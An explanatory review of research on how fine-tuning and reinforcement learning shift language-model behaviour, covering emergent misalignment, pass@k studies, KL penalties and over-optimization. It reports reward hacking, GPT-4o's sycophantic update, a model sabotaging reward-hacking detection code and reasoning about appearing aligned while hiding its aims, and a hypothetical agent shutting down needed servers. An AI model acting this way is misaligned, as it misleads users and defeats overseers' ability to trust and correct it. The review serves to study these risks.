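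Even ordinary data can cause some misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on chemistry questions from a public forum, paired with either the highest-voted or the lowest-voted human answer. The lowest-voted answers caused more misalignment, but the highest-voted ones caused some too. Fine-tuning may therefore undo some of a model's earlier safety training, whatever the new data contains.

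There are several competing explanations. One is that fine-tuning strengthens a "misaligned persona" that the model learned from human writing. Another is that the model infers a bad intention from the examples and applies it in other situations. A third, consistent with the chemistry results, is that new training makes the model forget old training. Domingues and colleagues point out that each explanation is based on different models, data and training methods, so no experiment has yet tested them against one another. Reinforcement learning can also produce the effect, including in training similar to that used for production models.

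### Keeping the change narrow, and undoing it

In 2026, Soligo and colleagues trained a model to give bad medical advice but little other bad advice. To do this, they had to add a KL penalty, which discouraged changes in the model's responses to prompts about other subjects. Without the penalty, training returned the model to general misalignment. Zhang and colleagues summarize the work as showing that a weight change producing general misalignment is much easier to reach than a narrow one. The general change is more efficient, meaning it fits the bad examples better than a narrow change of the same size, and more stable, meaning it survives more disturbance to the weights.

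Zhang and colleagues looked for a less demanding way to keep the change narrow. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice while raising and lowering the learning rate in several patterns. No pattern produced a model that learned the bad advice equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere. In most runs, the better a model fitted the bad examples, the more misaligned it became in general.

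The change has some limits. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) divided their training data by subject (medicine, finance and sports) and task (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). When a model was trained on one combination of subject and task, its misconduct spread quite easily to other subjects but less easily to other tasks. A model trained to give bad medical advice would also give bad financial advice and tutor badly, but it was less likely to produce a harmful summary. This may be partly because some requests have few harmful answers that would still make sense.

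Undoing the change is easier than containing it. Askin and colleagues trained their misaligned models on good answers from one cell at a time. Good answers from almost any cell brought misconduct close to zero, even when the cell shared neither the subject nor the task of the original bad data. This fits the idea that the bad examples moved the model in one general direction and that many kinds of good examples move it back.

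Rao and colleagues found that recovery from emergent misalignment is easy to overstate. In their first experiments, about 40 good examples almost eliminated misaligned answers, and further bad advice failed to bring them back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, much of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. They concluded that emergent misalignment is brittle and depends on superficial features of the data. Their results support this for the speed and permanence of recovery, but are weaker evidence against the effect itself, which the researchers reproduced with adapters of both sizes.

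Domingues and colleagues report that other countermeasures, such as extra penalties during training and limits on what an adapter may change, reduce the effect but do not remove it. Some only hide it, so the model passes the standard test but still misbehaves when a prompt resembles the original bad data.

### Adding and subtracting weight changes

Changes from fine-tuning are regular enough that researchers can do arithmetic with them. In one series of experiments, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on answers that showed a trait, such as flattering the user, and another copy on answers that showed the opposite. If θ₊ and θ₋ are the two copies' weights, then

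w = θ₊ − θ₋

is a direction in weight space for that trait. Adding a multiple of w to a model strengthened the trait, and subtracting it weakened the trait. The effect often carried over to unfamiliar questions better than the effect of activation steering, which adds a similar direction to the model's internal signals while it runs. One possible reason this works is that the changes are so small, compared with the weights, that their effects roughly add up.

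The researchers also built a direction for "evilness" and measured how closely other weight changes pointed along it. With a few exceptions, changes from training on datasets that cause emergent misalignment pointed along it more than changes from control datasets. A developer could in principle use this to spot a misaligned model before it gives a bad answer. The method might miss kinds of misalignment that people don't know how to demonstrate, and it would not detect a model that reasons its way to bad conduct while in use.

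These directions don't depend on any particular set of weights. In an operation called drop-and-rescale, a developer deletes most of an update's individual changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. Shiromani derives that keeping a share p of the changes adds noise with a KL divergence of about

(1 − p) / (p × ρ)

times the update's own, where ρ is the part of its leverage that comes from the pattern of increases and decreases. For reinforcement learning, ρ is typically about 600. Deleting 90 percent of the changes and multiplying the others by ten should then add only about 1.5 percent. Measurements agreed with the formula to within about a factor of two wherever the operation worked. An update can therefore be very short and still have its effect spread over so many weights that most of them are dispensable.

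### Internal changes with little visible effect

Rao and colleagues tracked the direction in which their adapters' weights moved throughout training. Earlier work had reported that this direction turned suddenly when misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues saw one such turn, about 200 steps in, but the model's answers did not change at that point. In later phases the direction turned back and forth repeatedly, whether the model was getting better or worse. A developer who watched only the direction of the weights would have learned little about the model's behavior.

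Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, found a similar mismatch inside the network. They fine-tuned four models on examples of helpful and harmless answers and recorded the internal activity that 750 prompts produced. They treated each prompt's activity as a point in space and measured how the clusters and loops among the points changed. These patterns changed most early in training. Yet the three models that had only been pretrained before the experiment still refused only 2 to 3 percent of harmful requests. The fourth had already been trained to follow instructions, and its refusal rate rose to between 8 and 40 percent, depending on the fine-tuning data.

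The three models' next-token probabilities did shift, so whether their behavior "changed" depends partly on how finely someone measures it. A refusal rate shows only whether a model answers or declines, and a model can change a lot without switching from one to the other.

### Creating conduct or selecting it

The mathematics results suggest that small updates mostly select among abilities a model already has, since 208 bits or a list of random word preferences cannot hold much of a skill. Gröger and colleagues tested their constant push on an arbitrary letter cipher and an arbitrary table of matching words, which no model could have learned before. If a constant push could only select existing abilities, it should have failed. The constant part of a LoRA adapter kept 74 percent of the gain on these rules, less than the 92 percent it kept on rules the models already knew, such as repeating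 the input. A push trained directly on the cipher or the table did as well as LoRA. So a constant push can store new information, and its success on a task does not prove that the model already had the ability.

Comparing checkpoints of a single model gives better evidence. Gröger and colleagues took checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-2-7B and tried to teach each one to answer in 42 non-Latin writing systems. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA worked for at least 40 of them, but a constant push worked for only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the two methods worked about equally well. It seems that fine-tuning had to build most of the ability in the early checkpoint but only had to switch it on in the later one.

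Emergent misalignment also looks more like selection. Askin and colleagues pretrained a small network on artificial tasks with two valid answers each, one labeled "aligned" and the other "misaligned". They trained the network to give aligned answers in every subject, then fine-tuned it on misaligned answers in a single subject. The misaligned answers spread furthest to other subjects in the tasks the network had learned best. For a hard task, they spread further if the pretraining data had contained more of them. Neither answer is harmful in itself, so the experiment tests how behavior spreads, not why a model would favor harm.

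Zhang and colleagues found that, in real models, internal activity before fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50 percent of the variation in how aligned the answers to different questions would be afterward. Much of the outcome was therefore already present in the starting model, but a good deal depended on the new data.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that trains a model only by deciding which weights to remove. This is weaker evidence for selection than it appears, because deciding whether to keep each of several billion weights can take several billion bits, compared with 208 for TinyLoRA. That is more than enough information to encode something the model had not already learned.

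Even if a small change only selects among behaviors the model already has, it can bring out behavior that developers had never seen. Suppose GPT-4o originally gave a certain kind of harmful answer once in a million times, and fine-tuning raised this to 20 percent. By the earlier formula for unlikely outcomes, this could require a change of as little as 2.3 nats per answer. A developer who had tested the original model with 10,000 questions would have had a 99 percent chance of never seeing such an answer.

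## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning exceeds the base model's range

The best experimental support for the argument from locality comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. In many of these experiments, nearly every problem the trained model solves is one the base model (here, the model before reinforcement learning) could already solve occasionally. If this held in general, developers could learn what a trained model can do by sampling the base model often enough.

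### The pass@k test

Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers to a problem is right. If each answer is right with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts and training raises this to 90 percent. Pass@1 rises by 89 points, but pass@256 was already 92 percent, so it has little room to improve. The base model should catch up as k grows if training only makes existing solutions more likely, but the trained model should stay ahead if training adds solutions that the base model lacks.

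The test cannot show that a solution is impossible for the base model, because a language model normally gives every possible text some probability. A problem that the base model solves once in 10,000 attempts has only a 2.5 percent chance of being solved within 256 attempts (pass@256), so it will usually look unsolvable.

### Evidence that training makes existing solutions likelier

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the test to models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per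 problem. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

Yue and colleagues also found that the trained model's answers were among the base model's most likely answers, but they checked this on only two problems. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k.

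One objection is that a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and has more chances to do so as k grows. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an answer only if its reasoning is also correct, and finds that the trained models then do better at every k. But Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck. Lucky answers can therefore explain only part of the result.

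Averages can hide which problems a model gains and loses. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models question by question, with at least 1,024 attempts at each question in its main comparisons. One model, ProRL, had an unusually long training run designed to keep it exploring. Its second version solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve. Both solved another 2,388. Some of these changes are due to chance, since a model that solves a question once in 4,096 attempts on average will miss it in 37 percent of tests with 4,096 attempts. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it does not explain why losses were more than three times as common.

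Training still made a large practical difference. On a set of hard graph-coloring puzzles, the model trained with ProRL was right 96 percent of the time with one attempt, compared with 12 percent for the base model. With 2,048 attempts, both solved every puzzle.

### Why training loses solutions

Suppose a model has two strategies. One solves 70 percent of problems and the other solves the remaining 30 percent, and the base model is equally likely to use either on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 50 percent and its pass@10 is 99.9 percent. If training makes the model use the first strategy 90 percent of the time, pass@1 rises to 66 percent but pass@10 falls to 89.5 percent, because the model now rarely tries the second strategy, which is the only one that solves the other problems.

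*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves a general version of this. If each strategy is the only one that solves some of the problems, any change that raises pass@1 must lower the chance of success on at least one problem. Liu concludes that reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of problems a model can solve. But the proof assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it leaves open whether training creates new ones. It also assumes that the model mixes its strategies in the same way on every problem.

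Real models can learn to choose a strategy to suit the problem. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forward from the start or backward from the result. Each strategy suited one of two kinds of puzzle, but the model at first chose between them at random. Reinforcement learning taught it to match the strategy to the puzzle, and its accuracy rose to at least 95 percent on both kinds. Models that had learned only one strategy leveled off at about 50 or 60 percent overall. The researchers saw no new strategies emerge, although their runs lasted only 500 to 1,000 steps and used a KL penalty.

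The choice of training problems also matters. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracked problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed in all of 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of them during ordinary training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. Most updates came from problems the model could already solve at least once in eight attempts. More training on such problems adds almost nothing to pass@256, but it narrows the range of the model's answers.

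When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. On a 2025 mathematics competition, a method based on this finding raised pass@256 from 53.3 to 63.3 percent, while ordinary training lowered it to 46.7 percent. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is three problems. But the experiment shows that the losses come partly from how developers train models, and that a fall in average pass@k can hide new solutions.

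### Evidence that training can create new solutions

*RL Grokking Recipe* gives one of the clearest examples of a trained model solving problems that its base model apparently could not. In it, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to solve puzzles based on an old computer game by writing programs in a language they had invented. The base model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

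Rewarding only complete solutions from the start did not work, because the model never produced one. Sun and colleagues therefore began by giving partial credit for each test a program passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, and the model still almost never produced a complete solution. They then rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1 percent for roughly 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100 percent.

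Partial solutions led the model to a full solution it would almost never have found by chance. A developer tracking only the success rate would have had almost no warning of this.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, used an artificial task so they could check every step a model took. The model had to reduce a string of letters to a single target letter, using rules that replace a group of letters with one letter. They trained the model from scratch on examples that applied one rule at a time. Solving the harder problems this way would have exceeded the model's 256-token limit, so it could solve them only by finding shortcuts.

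The base model solved 17.5 percent of 80 problems, and none of the 32 hardest, when given 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve even very hard problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several rules into one step. For example, if the rules change "ae" to "c" and "bc" to "a", the model could change "bae" directly to "a". It began using these shortcuts more often only after about 5,000 training iterations.

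The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so the model could also have earned it with invalid steps. After reinforcement learning, it used mostly valid ones, probably because the training compares successful and failed attempts at the same problem, and invalid steps were more common in the failures. A model trained only to imitate its own successful attempts used many more invalid steps. Abdulsalam and colleagues found similar valid shortcuts when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits.

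Agents that use tools may exceed their base models more often. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai and Shao (2026) found that a trained agent's lead over its base model grew as both got more attempts, the opposite of the usual result in mathematics. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also reports that trained agents stayed ahead as attempts increased. Zhai and Shao attribute their result to the trained agent's ability to combine steps across several rounds of interaction in ways that the base model does not manage, however many times it tries.

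Reinforcement learning still has clear limits. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that it improved models on familiar kinds of mathematics problems, but accuracy usually stayed near zero on problems that required a new kind of strategy. Sun and colleagues' models could solve harder versions of their training problems and combine skills they had learned separately, but they did poorly on problems that needed an entirely different approach.

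### What decides between the two results

By late 2026, researchers had begun to ask when each result occurs. Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that this depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning makes them more common. If it can do the separate steps but rarely combines them correctly, reinforcement learning may teach it to combine them. If it cannot do the steps, it usually needs other training first.

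Qu tested this on three small language models. Some could do each step reliably but did not improve with reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution that could earn a reward. After a modest amount of training on worked examples that combined the steps, they began to find some solutions by themselves, and reinforcement learning then improved them substantially.

Longer training may also matter. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that early training mostly changed how a model formatted its answers. When the researchers continued training for 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped, accuracy rose from 30 to 41 percent under lenient grading meant to ignore formatting.

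These results support a limited version of the argument from locality. Reinforcement learning seldom reaches a solution that the model has no practical way of approaching, but it can reach solutions far outside the base model's practical range if partial credit, easier problems or worked examples lead up to them.

Pass@k also does not fully test whether behavior has changed, because it measures whether a model solves a problem but not how. A model that switches from an honest method to one that fools the checker may get the same score. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, examined the structure of a model's solutions to number puzzles and found that it reused familiar subtasks in combinations absent from its training, which pass@k alone would not have revealed.

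### Why reinforcement learning stays close without a penalty

Most of these experiments test which problems a model can solve, but Shenfeld and colleagues studied what a model loses when it learns a new task. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they trained dozens of models with different settings, some by reinforcement learning and others by fine-tuning on example answers, and tested them on unrelated tasks. Among models that did equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier ability.

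Their smaller experiment with digits and clothing showed that KL divergence predicts forgetting much better than the size of the weight change does. The direction of the divergence mattered little, since divergence measured from the trained network to the original still accounted for 93 percent of the variation in forgetting.

Reinforcement learning differs from ordinary fine-tuning in two ways that might explain the smaller divergence. The model learns from its own answers, and it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods to separate these two factors. The methods that used the model's own answers kept it closer to the original, whether or not they also used wrong answers. Fine-tuning can also keep the model close. In the small experiment, fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimize the KL divergence caused even less forgetting than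 reinforcement learning.

The mathematics explains why a model's own answers have this effect. The policy closest to the original model, among those that always succeed at a task, keeps the original model's successful answers in the same proportions and drops the rest. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to this policy, even without a KL penalty.

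That policy may be unsafe. If a faulty set of tests accepts only programs that cheat, the closest policy that always earns the reward will always cheat.

Training methods that reach similar accuracy can also move a model's weights very different distances. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks in turn, using either ordinary reinforcement learning or evolution strategies, which adds random noise to copies of the model and moves the weights toward the copies that score best. Neither method used a KL penalty. Both reached similar accuracy, but evolution strategies moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far.

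Most of the extra movement was in directions that hardly affected performance on the tasks, but it still changed the model's behavior elsewhere. Training on mathematics shifted the model's answers to reading-comprehension questions by 0.23 nats with evolution strategies and 0.01 with reinforcement learning. Over all four tasks, the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell by 3.7 points with evolution strategies and rose by 0.8 with reinforcement learning. The difference in forgetting was far smaller than the difference in distance moved.

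Measurements of internal activity also suggest that reinforcement learning mostly adjusts what a model already has. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, studied two faults: getting stuck repeating the same text and agreeing with whatever the user believes. In 23 models, they identified the internal units that best indicated whether a fault was occurring, then found the few directions that captured most of the variation in those units' activity. They measured how much these directions rotated during training.

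Fine-tuning on example answers moved and rotated the directions considerably. Training on rewards left them mostly in place, but changed how often the model entered the states associated with the fault and how strongly those states affected its output. Wang and colleagues call the first effect rewriting and the second reweighting. The study covers only two faults, both present before training, so we can't infer from it how a model stores an ability it learns from scratch.

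### Over-optimization and the decline of the KL penalty

Developers originally added the KL penalty because language models exploited errors in learned reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2023). They used a large reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimized a language model to score well on the smaller models. As the language model moved away from its starting point, its score from the smaller models kept rising, while its score from the large model rose and then fell.

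They described these curves with simple formulas. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the improvement in the large model's score is about

d × (α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

d × (α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α and β are constants that depend on the method and the imitation's size. For best-of-n, the improvement peaks when d is α/(2β) and is gone when d is twice that, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

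Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the imitation reward model's score at a given KL divergence, but did not measurably improve the large reward model's score. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

Later work has explained part of this pattern. The theory of heavy-tailed errors identifies cases where a KL penalty cannot protect the true reward, and the occupancy experiments show that a penalty on visited states sometimes works better. Checkable rewards reduce the problem, but training for too long is still a risk. In Chen and colleagues' main run, success on the training problems rose from 69 to 77 percent after the fifth pass through the data, while accuracy on new problems stayed at about 72 percent. On two harder benchmarks, pass@256 fell from 75.2 to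 70.6 percent over the same period.

Developers now rely on the KL penalty much less. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, the first project to train language models on human preferences set a target KL divergence and automatically adjusted β to stay near it. Later projects mostly used a small fixed β, and many recipes for reasoning models use none. GLM-5's developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 were trained without a penalty or a reference policy. When Lambert's team trained an agent to work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the agent's reward, so they left it out.

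Lambert attributes the change to two things: checkable rewards are much harder to over-optimize than learned reward models, and in long tasks with tools, the gap between the policy that generated the training data and the policy being updated is a more urgent problem. Newer methods limit that gap, which makes training more stable but does not keep the model close to its starting point.

In most of these experiments, the models stayed close to their base models even without the penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues, Hoy and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all trained without one. When Yue and colleagues added a weak penalty, pass@1 stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower. ProRL used a penalty, but its developers periodically reset the reference policy, so the penalty limited how far the model moved from a more recent version of itself rather than from the base model.

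### Extreme behavior within the base model's range

A model that stays within its base model's range can still behave in extreme ways, because that range includes very unlikely behavior. Training can make such behavior common even if developers never saw it when testing the base model.

Long tasks can also combine ordinary steps into a result that the base model would almost never produce. For example, an agent assigned to cut a company's computing costs might find 30 servers that look idle, some of which hold backups or run jobs needed once a year. Suppose the base model would shut down any one of them 20 percent of the time, and training on cost savings raises this to 95 percent. If the decisions are independent, the chance that the agent shuts down all 30 rises from about one in 10²¹ to 21 percent.

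No developer would find the complete outcome by sampling the base model, but 20 samples of any single decision would almost certainly include a shutdown. The KL divergence is about 1.3 nats per decision and 40 nats for the whole task. If the agent writes 1,000 tokens before each decision, the divergence averages only 0.0013 nats per token.

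## Observations of released AI models and of biological evolution

Developers seldom publish how far training moved a released model's weights or how far its outputs drifted from a reference policy, so observed cases cannot show that a small change produced a strange result. They are still useful for seeing whether systems built by small training steps behave in ways their developers did not expect, and how much that matters once many people use them. Human evolution is a rough comparison for which geneticists have measured the size of the change in DNA, but it differs from AI training in important ways.

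### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that the model endorsed harmful statements.

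OpenAI builds such an update by testing many minor adjustments separately and then combining them. This one included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

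Separate tests could miss this. Suppose the main reward subtracts 1 point for a flattering answer, and each of three adjustments adds 0.4 points. The total reward for flattery is −0.6 points with any one adjustment, −0.2 with any two, and +0.2 with all three, so training encourages flattery only when all three are combined.

The results of OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. However, that trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to the reward, so it was likely to share the reward's bias. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

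By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see the problem in early use. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. This altered the model's behavior without changing its weights, and OpenAI says it reduced much of the harm. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI has not said how far the update moved the weights or the output probabilities, so it is unclear whether the change was small by either measure. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the update seems to have strengthened a tendency the model already had. Flattery is also very different from the bizarre plans that an argmax search might choose.

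The case does count against expecting a modest change to have modest consequences. OpenAI had thought the update would be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If each had one conversation a week, and the update made harmful encouragement one percentage point more common, it would occur in five million more conversations a week. A trial with a few thousand users might not detect a rise of one percentage point in a behavior that nobody was measuring.

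### Misalignment from reward hacking

Sycophancy resembles what the faulty reward favored. But in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers found that training on one kind of cheating could lead to quite different kinds of bad conduct. The model was built for research and never released, but its reinforcement learning used programming tasks from Anthropic's real training.

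The researchers further trained a pretrained model on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. One trick is to end the program early with a signal that means success, so that the tests never run. They then trained the model on tasks they knew were vulnerable to these tricks. It learned to cheat, and at about the same point its scores worsened on every misalignment evaluation, although nobody had trained it in any of the behaviors those evaluations measured.

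When the researchers asked the model to help with the code for a project on detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of attempts. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. Ordinary safety training on chats then made the model behave well in chats, but it remained misaligned in some tasks where it acted as an agent.

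Fine-tuning experiments had already shown that narrow training can have broad effects, but here the effects came from reinforcement learning on rewards that a developer might actually use. This is good evidence that the consequences of a reward hack can extend well beyond the hacked task. It is weaker evidence about how often this happens by accident, because the researchers told the model about the tricks and chose tasks where they worked.

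In the runs most informative for the argument from locality, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated in more than 99 percent of attempts, but its misalignment on other tasks fell by 75 to 90 percent. Two models can thus behave almost identically on the training tasks and very differently elsewhere, so a developer could not have distinguished these two by comparing only how often they cheated.

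The study does not show how far the weights of the misaligned models moved. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked the strongest components of the weight change during training, in smaller experiments on mathematics problems. The directions of these components changed much more in runs that ended in reward hacking than in clean runs. Restricting each update to directions that a clean run had used delayed the hacking and preserved more of the model's real ability.

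Their result suggests that the direction of a weight change can be a better warning sign than its size. But checking the direction requires a clean run for comparison, which a developer who has not noticed the flaw in a reward may not have. Rao and colleagues' adapters also changed direction repeatedly without a matching change in behavior, so a change in direction is not a reliable warning by itself.

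### Mathematical results without precedent

Small training steps can also lead to unfamiliar results that people want. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the statement and proof are correct. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the same release also proves a generalized version, which covers a wider family of functions.

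Neither result could have been in the training data, because nobody had found it before. A system trained by gradient descent, in very many small steps, can therefore produce something that was not in its training examples. These cases are evidence against inferring that a model's outputs will be familiar because its training steps are small.

But the parts of these results may be familiar. Rubinstein is compiling a list of the published theorems that the Lean proof uses. In an earlier result, from August 2026, Claude raised from 41.6 to 67.2 percent the share of the zeta function's zeros known to lie where the Riemann hypothesis places them. Anthropic said that this work also drew on decades of research by mathematicians.

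The results are also weak evidence about what a strict KL penalty would prevent. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 intermediate results, and a reference model proves each one correctly in 1 percent of attempts. A single pass would get the whole proof right about once in 10²⁰⁰⁰ tries. If a proof checker tests each part separately, the model needs only about 100 attempts per part, or 100,000 in all. The model is still the reference policy, so it produces the proof with zero KL divergence from that policy. A policy that reliably wrote the whole proof in a single pass would have a KL divergence of about 4,600 nats from the reference.

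Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of Claude's success came from repeated attempts, from reinforcement learning or from the mathematician's guidance. The example shows only that a constraint on a model's policy does not necessarily constrain a larger system that checks and combines the model's outputs. The same applies to harmful plans if the system can tell from its environment which steps have worked. For instance, a program that tries to break into a computer usually gets an error message when it fails.

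### How different humans and chimpanzees are

Evolution by natural selection is another local optimizer. Each generation differs slightly from the last, and variants that leave more offspring become more common. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dates the split between the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. At 25 years per generation, that is roughly 240,000 generations in each line. There are now more than eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand wild chimpanzees, and people have altered most of the planet's land.

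The classic measurement of the genetic distance between humans and chimpanzees is Mary-Claire King and Allan Wilson's *Evolution at two levels in humans and chimpanzees* (1975). They compared 13 proteins and found 19 differences among 2,633 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. That is 7.2 differences per thousand, as calculated in Memorial University's *Apes and Humans are 99% similar* (2012). A less direct method, based on how 44 proteins moved through a gel, gave 8.2 per thousand. King and Wilson also estimated the difference in DNA at about 1.1 percent, based on the temperature at which paired human and chimpanzee strands separated.

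They concluded that such small differences in proteins could not explain such large differences in anatomy and behavior. They proposed that the main cause was mutations that change when and where genes are active, rather than which proteins those genes produce.

Later measurements confirm the rough figure for DNA that lines up between the two species, but show larger differences elsewhere. The Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium (2005), in *Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome and comparison with the human genome*, found that about 35 million single letters differed, or 1.23 percent. There were also about five million insertions and deletions, which leave around 1.5 percent of each species' DNA with no counterpart in the other. The typical protein differed by only two amino acids, and 29 percent of proteins were identical. A more complete comparison in *MUMmer4*, a paper about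 a program for aligning genomes, put the difference at 1.93 percent.

Yoo and colleagues report that, across several ape species and not just humans and chimpanzees, between 12.5 and 27.3 percent of an ape genome does not align one-to-one with another. Part of this reflects the difficulty of aligning repetitive DNA. Even so, the claim that humans and chimpanzees are "99 percent the same" describes only the parts of their genomes that are easy to compare. The size of the difference between two genomes depends on how it is measured, as it does with neural networks.

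Most of the 35 million differences probably have little effect. The consortium attributes the majority to random genetic drift, with a minority of important changes that are hard to find among them. Weight space similarly has many directions in which a change barely affects the model's behavior and a few in which it has a large effect.

Biologists understand some of these sensitive places well. *Evolution at Two Levels* (Carroll, 2005) describes populations of stickleback fish that have lost most of their pelvic fins. The fish still have an intact *Pitx1* gene, which codes for a protein that helps build the fins, but they have apparently lost the use of a nearby stretch of DNA that switches the gene on in that part of the body. Because the protein is also used elsewhere in the body, a change to it could have damaged several organs, while a change to this one switch removes the fins without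 affecting the rest of the fish. Carroll argues that changes of this kind account for most of the evolution of animal form, though the direct evidence in 2005 was modest.

### What evolution implies for AI

Some AI safety researchers treat human evolution as a warning. Yudkowsky points out that natural selection favored only leaving descendants, yet produced people who use contraception and prefer ice cream to anything their ancestors ate. On this view, optimizing in small steps for a very long time can still produce a mind with goals other than the one it was optimized for, and these goals become visible only when circumstances change.

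Evolution slowly produced brains that learn, and those brains then gained abilities far faster than evolution could add them. Some people argue that gradient descent might similarly build a system with its own, faster way of improving, so that its abilities jump suddenly. They call this jump a "sharp left turn".

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison mainly because evolution and gradient descent adjust different things. Evolution changes the genome, which sets up a brain and its way of learning. A person's acquired knowledge and values are in the connections between brain cells, which children do not inherit. In AI, the closest match to the genome is the training code, and the closest match to the connections is the weights, which gradient descent changes directly.

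If that is right, the chimpanzee comparison is weak evidence about fine-tuning, because a human and a chimpanzee are more like two models trained from scratch with slightly different code. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and a programmer can triple the size of a network by changing one number in a file. After separate training, the two networks would have entirely different weights. Defenders of the argument from locality don't claim that a small edit to the training code must have a small effect.

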